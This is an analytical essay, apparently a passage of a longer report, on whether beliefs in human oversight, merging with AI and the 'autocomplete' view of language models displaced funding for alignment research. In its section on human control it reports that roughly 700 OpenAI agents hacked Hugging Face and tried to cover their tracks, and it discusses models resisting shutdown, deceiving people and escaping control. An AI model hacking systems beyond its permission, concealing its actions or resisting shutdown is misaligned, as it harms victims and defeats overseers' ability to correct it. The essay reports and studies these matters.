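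DARPA's programme almost certainly didn't replace alignment research. Without it, the agency would probably have spent the money on other military AI projects, since alignment had hardly any presence in the Pentagon in 2017. But explanations haven't done much to fulfil the promise of a human in the loop. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct.

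Human-centred AI could more plausibly have displaced safety research, because some of its money comes from private donors who could have funded alignment instead. Stanford University opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019 to study subjects such as medicine, work and education. A donor who thought that keeping people at the centre of AI would also keep it safe might have given there and believed that the problem was being dealt with. But most donors to a university institute would probably never have supported a group like MIRI. The institute also houses a centre that tests language models, which counts as safety research under a broad definition.

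The best place to look for lost funding is the National Science Foundation's late start on AI safety, which held back an estimated $20 million to $60 million. If officials' faith in human oversight explains a tenth of that, it displaced or delayed $2 million to $6 million.

Even a tenth may be too high an estimate. The government's 2016 research plan listed human–AI collaboration and AI safety as separate strategies, so it didn't present one as a replacement for the other. The belief that advanced AI was far away may also explain part of the late start, and the two effects overlap if the same officials also believed in the promise of human oversight. Some AI researchers have told interviewers that human oversight is a reason not to worry, so the promise may have reduced the time researchers spent on safety more than it reduced grants.

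The promise of a human in the loop has more plausibly displaced research on whether human oversight works than safety research as a whole. Green describes effective human oversight as an "uninterrogated assumption" of the policies he reviewed. An agency that doubted the assumption would have had to pay for trials like the one with the radiologists, using its own staff and software. These trials are cheap compared with the systems they test and would count as safety research under a broad definition.

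### Making the promise true

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers in this field try to change the supervisor's job so that it requires less knowledge and less constant attention.

One approach is to break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. A supervisor who can't judge a long computer program might still be able to judge one function at a time. Another approach is to have a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's work, so the person only has to decide whether each alleged flaw is real. In debate, two systems argue for different answers and a person picks a winner. All of these rely on criticisms being easier to check than to find, which is often but not always true.

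To test whether a supervision method works, researchers need questions that the supervisor can't answer but somebody else can. Khan and colleagues did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, while two language models that had the text argued for opposing answers. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The result suggests people can sometimes supervise a system that knows more than they do, though few real disputes have such a convenient source of evidence.

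Eric Schmidt, who suggested in 2016 that humans would notice AI getting out of hand, later helped to pay for this kind of research. In December 2023 he and OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme for work on the safety of AI systems more capable than people, including scalable oversight. The seven-year gap is weak evidence that his earlier confidence held him back, because AI improved enormously in between and many people without that confidence also waited until 2023.

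### Human control as a requirement

The evidence on automation bias doesn't show that people should give up control. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had picked up nothing. Unlike the radiologists, Petrov had a strong reason to doubt the machine and a source of information that didn't depend on it.

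Human control also matters for reasons other than catching errors. If an algorithm wrongly denies somebody a loan or orders an attack on the wrong building, a person should have to answer for it. People may also want to make certain decisions themselves, even if a machine would decide better. And control is a useful safeguard while nobody can show that an AI system has the goals its developers intended. A working off switch is worth having even if supervisors miss most small mistakes, because they may still notice a very large one.

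Microsoft tried to turn the requirement into rules in September 2026 by publishing a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Microsoft wants the 37-page code to guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways that people understand. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). He called it urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and had at times tried to cover their tracks.

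Writing such a code is easier than getting a model to follow it. Getting a model to accept shutdown, even when that would stop it from finishing its task, is one of the oldest problems in alignment, so Microsoft can't keep its promise without alignment research. The company seems to accept that training might fail. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it also tests its most advanced models for "loss of control", including the ability to deceive people and avoid being shut down.

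In November, AI leaders argued over how much control people should keep. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. It cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one in February about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also defended human agency.

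Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguishes letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view on letting AI complete tasks is "mixed", and that he thinks using AI to build the next AI systems may need limits. Axios stood by its original report.

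Amodei's distinction fits the human-factors evidence fairly well. A legislature sets rules for a government department, controls its budget and can close it down, all without checking every decision the department makes. People could control AI in a similar way, which would avoid relying on bored or hurried reviewers. But they would still need to know whether the systems were following the rules, and that would become harder to find out as they handed over more work.

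He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they were building. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had made a related complaint about the whole industry in October. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in AI largely expected machines to take over running society because they thought it inevitable rather than good. Anyone who thinks this outcome is inevitable has little reason to fund research on keeping people in control, so fatalism could displace safety work just as reassurance could.

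On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far its capabilities exceed people's. Such a limit would require OpenAI to give something up, so the argument is more than a comforting slogan if the company keeps to the limit.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan. His *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) argues that most of them know people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer, and that the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Scalable oversight is an attempt to find another alternative, but it has so far succeeded mostly on questions whose answers researchers already knew.

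## Has the hope of merging with AI drawn money away from alignment?

The hope of merging with AI has probably drawn at most a few million dollars away from alignment. Neuralink and Merge Labs, the two brain-interface companies most closely tied to the idea, have raised about $1.5 billion. Most of that came from investors seeking a profit, who would not have given it to a safety institute. Elon Musk is the main exception. He gave $10 million for safety research in 2015, then settled on merging as his answer to the danger of AI and put about $100 million into Neuralink.

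### From Kurzweil to Neuralink

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that tiny robots in the bloodstream would link people's brains to computers, and that by 2045 human thinking would be far more artificial than biological. On this view, superhuman intelligence will still be human, because people will have merged with the machines. But Kurzweil also wrote that no technical measure could fully protect people from a greater intelligence, and he hoped that an open market would lead developers to build widely shared values into AI. That view makes safety research look more futile than unnecessary, yet he spent several years on the board of the Singularity Institute.

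Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to pursue the idea of merging with AI. He argued that people were already cyborgs, since they kept part of their memory on phones and computers, but that the connection between person and device was too slow. Neuralink would speed it up by replacing thumbs on a screen with electrodes in the brain. When he confirmed the company's name in 2017, he cited the "existential risk" of not working on brain interfaces, according to Techlife News. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports him as saying that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI.

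Musk made his clearest statement in September 2016, in an interview with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Musk said that if everyone who wanted such an interface could have one, it would solve the control problem, because people would collectively be the AI. "The control problem" was a common name for the challenge of keeping a superhuman AI from acting against people's interests, so Musk was offering merger as a substitute for solving alignment directly.

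Altman also came to merger through worry about AI. His posts from early 2015, which *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces, explain why people should fear machine intelligence and what they should do about it. He wanted governments to pay for safety research, and he named merger as the most optimistic long-term outcome. Two years later, Altman, in *The Merge*, called it "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he foresaw was for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

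As its holders put it, the argument runs:

1. AI will become far more capable than people, and nobody can prevent this for long.
2. If people and AI stay separate, they will compete to be the dominant species, and people will lose.
3. If people join with AI, they have no rival. Whatever makes the AI more capable makes them more capable too, so it can't leave them behind.
4. The joining has already begun with phones and social media, and better interfaces will complete it.

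Altman's version doesn't require surgery, since he thought becoming close friends with a chatbot might count. In 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", TechRadar reported. A 2026 article reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society says the view is common in Silicon Valley but that there is good reason to be sceptical of it. The article describes a TED talk in which D. Scott Phoenix predicts that people will resist brain chips for a while, as some resisted smartphones, then give in once a colleague has one.

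### Who would be in charge of the merged mind?

The third step fails if the human half contributes too little. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing or playing a video game, although their senses take in about a billion. Ten bits is enough to pick one option out of 1,024. They argued that the limit lies in the brain, not the fingers, so an implant wouldn't remove it. An implant can greatly help a paralysed person, who has lost the usual ways of conveying those 10 bits, but a healthy person could get much the same result with a telephone.

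Suppose the AI half of a merged mind makes a million yes-or-no choices every second. The human half can decide ten of them, leaving 999,990 to the AI.

Merging with AI would still require solving the alignment problem, even if, as a defender of merger can argue, steering takes very little information. A driver can control a two-ton car with a few small movements because the car goes where the wheels point. But the AI half would have to carry out the person's intentions in all the choices it made alone.

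Musk told Tim Urban, for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, that AI could be a third layer of the brain that serves the other two. He compared it to the cortex, which handles planning and is much smarter than the limbic system, which produces hunger, fear and desire, yet works mostly to satisfy those drives. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and die together, whereas developers train AI separately and it would keep running if the person died. Even the cortex sometimes overrules the limbic system, as when someone sticks to a diet despite being hungry.

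Hudson (2017), replying to Altman's essay, noticed a related assumption that the machines will want to bring people with them. For them to want this, somebody must already have solved much of alignment, and it's hard to see why they would agree to the merger otherwise.

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, made a better case for merger as a safety measure in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that if a person takes part in every step of a decision, developers have less reason to hand high-level planning to an AI, so less depends on the AI's own goals. This treats merger as one approach to alignment. The estimate that human thought runs at 10 bits per second is still a problem for this approach, as is Branwen's point that people slow down any system that waits for them, because a company could always build a faster AI that doesn't include a person.

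Implants may also arrive too late. In 2017 Musk hoped to bring a product to market in about four years, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2017), but Neuralink took nearly seven years to reach its first patient. That patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. In January 2024 he received an implant that lets him move a cursor by thought, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay. By June 2025 five people had implants, and by early 2026 the company's trials had 21 participants.

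Musk's own forecasts leave little time for people to merge with AI. In July 2026 he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people would no longer be in control in ten, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). If surgeons started tomorrow and gave implants to a million people a year, they would reach about one person in 800 within ten years. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid surgery. Its technology might therefore spread faster, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company admits development will take a long time.

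### Two kinds of money

| Payment | Date | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to the Future of Life Institute | January 2015 | $10m | Gift |
| Musk to OpenAI | From 2015 | Under $45m | Gift |
| Musk to Neuralink | By July 2019 | About $100m | Investment |
| All listed investors in Neuralink | 2017–2025 | $1,244m | Investment |
| All investors in Merge Labs | January 2026 | About $252m | Investment |

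Musk said he was giving the $10 million because he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had called safety important, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced that most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. By July, 37 research groups had shared about $7 million, according to Fortune (2015).

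The Neuralink total comes from PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which adds up five rounds. More than half of it is the $650 million the company announced in June 2025. The true figure is probably higher. The index lists only $66 million up to July 2019, when the New York Times reported that Neuralink had received $158 million, $100 million of it from Musk. Exa's *How Much Did Neuralink Raise?* also mentions an investment of undisclosed size in May 2026.

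Merge Labs raised $252 million according to Bloomberg and $250 million according to TechCrunch, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) notes. OpenAI put in more than any other investor, but The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* says the exact amount is unknown. OpenAI's announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), doesn't give the amount either. It justifies the investment by saying that better interfaces make computers more useful, and the only safety it mentions is that of the devices. Unlike Altman's essay, it doesn't mention merging with AI as a plan for surviving superhuman AI.

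Neuralink has raised about 124 times what Musk gave for safety research in 2015, but this ratio, like the one for Anthropic's share offering, is a poor guide to whether the money would otherwise have gone to alignment.

Investors who bought Neuralink shares in 2025 have done well so far. The round valued the company at $9 billion, up from around $3.5 billion two years earlier, according to pharmaphorum's *Neuralink raises $650m to widen use of brain implants*. Business Insider reported in July 2026 that recent private trades had valued it at up to $42 billion. The 2025 investors included ARK, Founders Fund and Sequoia, according to Bloomberg's *Neuralink Raises $650 Million in Late-Stage Funding Round* (2025). Firms like these invest other people's money for profit, so without Neuralink they would have bought shares in something else. A few might have backed a company that sells AI safety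 products, but there haven't been many such companies.

Much of the money in brain interfaces also has little to do with merging with AI. PL Neuro's index covers 31 companies with $4.32 billion between them, and Neuralink and Merge Labs account for about a third of that. Science Corporation, whose founder Max Hodak also co-founded Neuralink, raised $400 million in November 2026 to bring a sight-restoring chip to the United States (Dina, 2026, *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*). Even Neuralink told investors in its 2025 round that it would reach more patients as well as "deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence", according to MedTech Dive, so some of them may have cared only about the patients.

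### The people who might have paid for alignment instead

That leaves people who worried about AI, had money of their own and chose merger, and Musk fits this description best. On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, he said that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, that nobody had listened, and that if you can't beat it you should join it. By his own account, he turned to merger as a replacement for regulation. He didn't say that he had considered funding more alignment research and decided against it.

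Musk was also funding another response to the risk from AI at the same time. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he feared that Google would control advanced AI. OpenAI later put his donations at less than $45 million. He left its board in 2018 after a dispute over who would run it, and that dispute explains the end of his donations much better than Neuralink does.

What would Musk have done with the $100 million if he had thought merger was hopeless? Tesla was desperately short of cash in 2018, and Musk has usually preferred starting companies to making grants. A second gift the size of the first is a reasonable upper guess. If there was a one-in-four chance that he would have made it, merger displaced

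0.25 × $10m = $2.5m.

The one-in-four figure is a guess, and the true figure might be zero or negative. Researchers could have used the money, since the 2015 competition drew more good proposals than it could fund. But Musk talked about the dangers of AI whenever he talked about Neuralink, and NeuroLogica Blog introduced the company as an attempt to thwart the threat from AI. Some readers may have taken that threat more seriously as a result.

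Altman is a weaker candidate. OpenAI, which he runs, has employed alignment researchers since its early years, and *The Merge* ends with a call for worldwide coordination, which suggests he doesn't think the problem will solve itself. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI in May 2024, he complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, but he didn't mention brain interfaces. The money for Merge Labs could have gone to safety work, but so could everything else OpenAI spends, and the OpenAI Foundation expects to give about as much to safety and related causes in 2026 as Merge Labs raised from all its investors.

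Bryan Johnson put $100 million of his own money into Kernel, another brain-interface company, in 2016. He wanted people to evolve alongside AI, but he saw AI more as an opportunity than as a threat, so he probably wouldn't have spent the money on alignment otherwise.

Buterin gave millions to MIRI and made the $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute. His giving shows that the idea of merging with AI can appeal to someone who takes the danger seriously enough to fund work on it. But both gifts came in 2021, before his essay, so they don't prove that donors who believe in merger stay as generous.

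A little AI safety money has gone directly to work on merging people with AI. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, offers AI safety grants for neurotechnology, as well as for computer security and research on groups of AI systems. The whole programme is worth only a few million dollars a year. Whether its neurotechnology grants draw money away from safety research depends on how broadly one defines that research.

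None of the safety funders or researchers discussed so far is on record as having dropped or reduced alignment work because of merger. Karnofsky, who left the fullest account of why a funder held back, cited experts' silence and the idea of tool AI. A wider search might find a case, but a rich technologist who never funded safety would have had no reason to explain why. The closest public statement is *Humanity's Next Leap*, from Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI. *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. As Musk does, it présents merger as an alternative to such limits, saying the "accelerated fusion of man and machine" could help people keep their grasp on the world.

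The two most famous backers of merging with AI have since changed their emphasis. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", which is closer to the tool AI story. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his 2017 essay. Musk still presents implants as a way to keep pace with superintelligent AI, according to *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026). But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that in October he suggested humanity could count it a success to have been the bootloader for machine intelligence. Altman hoped in 2017 that a merger would prevent that outcome.

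## Did the autocomplete claim slow the response to language models?

Safety research grew fastest in the years when the autocomplete claim was best known, so the claim can't have held it back by much. It may have delayed some researchers by a few months. Its effect on funding looks even smaller. The foundations closest to this view of AI have promised hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with present harms, but even if they had never heard the claim, they would probably have spent nearly all of that money on subjects such as democracy, education and the arts.

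The autocomplete claim is a reassuring story, but its most famous slogan, "stochastic parrots," comes from a paper warning about language models. Many people who doubt that these models are intelligent also want stricter rules for the companies that make them.

### What predicting the next word rules out

The first half of the claim is true. Developers begin by training a language model on a huge amount of text. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

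People then infer that such a system can't plan, act or do serious harm. This doesn't follow, because you can describe any writer in the same way. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This rule applies to any writer. If a chess grandmaster writes down her moves, some set of next-word probabilities describes her play exactly, and a machine with those probabilities would play as well as she does. The equation doesn't prove that training can produce such a machine. But "it only predicts the next word" describes the form of a model's output and doesn't limit how skilled the model can be.

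In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for that skill by training a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers found a map of the board inside it. When they altered the map, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

After training a model to predict text, developers also use reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the model when a program it writes passes a set of tests. The model then becomes more likely to produce words that earn rewards, even where a human writer would probably have used different ones. Developers also surround the model with a scaffold, which is software that carries out the commands in its output and reports the results. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the scaffold deletes the file, so a system like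 this can do damage whether or not it wants anything. The "master" program that Jaan Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011 was much the same idea.

By autumn 2026, critics of the autocomplete claim had plenty of results to cite. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent but thinks a responsible sceptic can no longer dismiss language models as "fancy auto-complete". In 2026 alone, these systems found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that the best agents can complete about half the time, measured by how long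 the tasks take a skilled person, has doubled every three to four months.

Agents still fail at a lot of ordinary paid work. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that AI systems could complete 16.1% of a set of online freelance projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% nine months earlier.

Some of the industry's most persistent critics accept the general trend. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google hadn't released the code. But they agreed that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

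The claim still contains a useful warning about chatbots. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that people mistake more plausible and complex sentences for evidence of thought, and then trust brittle systems with work those systems can't do. That can happen in conversation, but it is a poor explanation of a computer-checked proof, because the checker rejects a false proof however well it reads.

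### From a warning to a slogan

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021. They described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about harm, including the energy that large models use and training data too vast to document or to clear of racism and sexism. They worried that readers would find meaning in fluent text that had none, and that extremists could use such text for propaganda. They also thought the race to build larger models was taking effort away from better research, and they wanted developers to weigh these problems before building anything bigger.

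"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is reassuring only if readers remember the comparison to a parrot and forget the dangers the paper describes. Its authors did reject the fear of runaway AI, though. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models in March 2023, its open letter cited their paper as evidence of risk. They replied that the letter focused on an imagined future and ignored the harm companies were already doing to people.

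That same month, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a stronger version of the claim in the *New York Times*. They argued that people form explanations from small amounts of information, whereas ChatGPT matches patterns in enormous amounts of it. They concluded that its kind of machine learning could never reason as people do. They suggested, for example, that it might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Chatbots now read the sentence correctly. A donor who believed the essay would have had little reason to fear that language models could lead to superhuman AI, though Chomsky and his co-authors also thought the technology would degrade science and ethics.

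In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in a report on large language models that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It wanted the government to focus more on immediate problems such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright.

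The report based its case more on timing than on the autocomplete claim. It still recommended that Britain's new AI Safety Institute assess how engineering work might lead to a catastrophe and what the warning signs would be, which is safety research under most definitions. The institute launched an international fund for alignment research in July 2025, so the report evidently didn't end British interest in the subject.

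### Normal technology

The most influential recent alternative to the fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on the autocomplete claim. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. They expected large economic effects to take decades, because companies have to turn a new method into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work.

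They concluded that safety risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many places to intervene outside the model. In their phishing example, a model can't reliably tell whether a polite email to an accountant is a fraud, so the better defences are email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would control AI systems through auditing and monitoring.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) tells a reassuring story about alignment in particular. It says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. It also insists that its point is not "nothing to see here" and says that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title in an ideal world.

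Other people had trouble with the title too. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, admired it as a catchphrase but expected people to misinterpret it, and stressed that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk against the label, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. This explanation is a guess about readers' motives, and the same guess could be made about any comforting argument, including a correct one.

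The main reply on safety came from the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that control matters while AI is near human level, because it would give people time to find something better. But it doubts that control would hold against a system far more capable than its supervisors. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy even if its computer security is excellent.

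They also disagree about how to treat an uncertain risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 when astronomers first assessed it in early 2025. The AI Futures Project objects that calling a risk speculative is no reason to neglect it, and points to commentators who thought in early March 2020 that a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

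The asteroid example helps the case for safety research more than it hurts it. Astronomers resolved the uncertainty by looking more carefully, which took telescopes and staff. If research can show whether misalignment is a real danger, a funder who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's definition has a good reason to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

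They have since said where their view might fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In a separate note, he said he saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was close. But he thought a fully closed loop, in which AI builds better AI without people involved, could break human control and would be a good target for regulation.

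The essay came out too late to explain low spending before 2025, and Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants in the year it was published. The essay may affect funding more from now on. Narayanan has presented its thesis in slides for the World Bank, and he and Kapoor planned to finish a book on it in late 2026. If they persuaded a funder, it would probably move money from alignment to monitoring, auditing and defences against misuse, which would reduce alignment research but not necessarily safety research as a whole.

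### Ethics and safety

Most arguments over the autocomplete claim have been between two groups of researchers who both think AI is dangerous. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the usual caricature of these groups. AI ethics researchers are said to care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and to trace these problems to society, while AI safety researchers are said to care about extinction and treat it as a technical problem. In practice, the two groups' views overlap a good deal, but the caricature affects which researchers trust each other.

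The ethics side complains that the safety side comes from a narrow, privileged group and has taken more than its share of money, students and government attention. The safety side complains that it gets insults instead of arguments, and that colleagues dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without asking whether they could become the basis of autonomous agents. Language models have since become the basis of such agents, so the complaint about dismissing them has held up well.

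According to Bristow and colleagues, the two sides differ most over how likely AI is to escape human control. The autocomplete claim bears on this disagreement because it is a reason to think the chance is negligible. But the sides also have different values. Many ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worst off, and would choose to work on wrongful arrests or unfair loan decisions even if they thought extinction fairly likely. Most of them would probably not have worked on alignment even if no one had ever made the autocomplete claim.

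The sceptics do not sound as if they have won the argument. Salvaggio writes that the existential-risk movement has been much more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists than sceptics have. Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. He says this happens at least once a year.

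### The case against making extinction a priority

People can reject the autocomplete claim and still think existential risk gets too much attention. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four researchers at Google and two Montreal universities (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues), takes this position. It says that today's models arguably have a form of intelligence, and assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible.

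They observe that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI can't do any of these. It relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligent system would presumably understand this and keep its suppliers alive. It could do without them only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. That would take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and people could intervene at every step. An AI in charge of nuclear or biological weapons would be dangerous, perhaps equally so if it were stupid, so the remedy is to keep AI away from such weapons. If an AI might manipulate people into helping it, the practical response is to fight the scams and misinformation that already exist.

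Richards and colleagues also argue that priorities matter because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. Some rules would also conflict. Limits on releasing models openly might help prevent a runaway system, but would make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI or compete with the largest companies. They compare the demand to put extinction first with Pascal's wager, which resembles the Pascal's Mugging that Karnofsky distrusted but has eternal damnation at stake. They think humanity was right to spend little on asteroids and concentrate on problems such as clean energy. They oppose treating existential risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they don't want research on it to stop.

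The non-profit AlgorithmWatch objects to putting numbers on the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp point out that there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds, so the published probabilities are personal opinions. They argue that even a 1% chance, multiplied by countless future generations, will outweigh any present injustice. The method also favours dangers that are easy to model. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate against some later threat, but hardly anyone calculates the odds of that. Companies, they say, can readily fund research on extinction because it doesn't threaten their current business.

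People who doubt the largest danger from AI can still want tough action on AI companies now. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that Anthropic or OpenAI could build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport), he blames their pursuit of it for reckless experiments like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, and calls for outside intervention.

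### How low is low enough?

In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday. He mainly argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial flying as a very rough standard. It has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10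 million flights. He treats this as an upper limit on the risk people should accept from something that could kill everyone.

Richards and colleagues call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility". If that means a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk is 10,000 times Price's limit. To get under the limit, they would have to be more than 99.99999% sure that rogue AI won't cause extinction.

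Pascal's wager is a weaker objection to Price than to the people Müller and Spielkamp have in mind, because Price's argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes or distant generations. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all eight billion people alive means eight million expected deaths. Price accepts that a vanishingly small probability shouldn't be enough to block every project, but says leading AI scientists give probabilities that are very far from tiny. Müller and Spielkamp would answer that these are still only opinions. Price replies that NASA's engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that experts' rough judgements are the best basis available when a choice is unavoidable.

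The asteroid comparison also weakens the critics' case. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether it could change the asteroid's course. The mission cost about $325 million, more than all the itemised grants to AI safety in 2022 and 2023 combined.

Checkpoints are a better argument for calm, but people have to monitor them. That requires evaluations that show when an AI system no longer needs people for some important task, and responding requires research on control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk as a whole because they find rogue AI implausible, even though very capable AI could also be disastrous by making dangerous technologies easier to build.

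Price's rule only requires funders not to ignore a risk, though. It doesn't determine how much they should spend or whether the available research would help. A foundation could accept the rule, see that Open Philanthropy was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year to address the risk, and reasonably put its own money into work on wrongful arrests.

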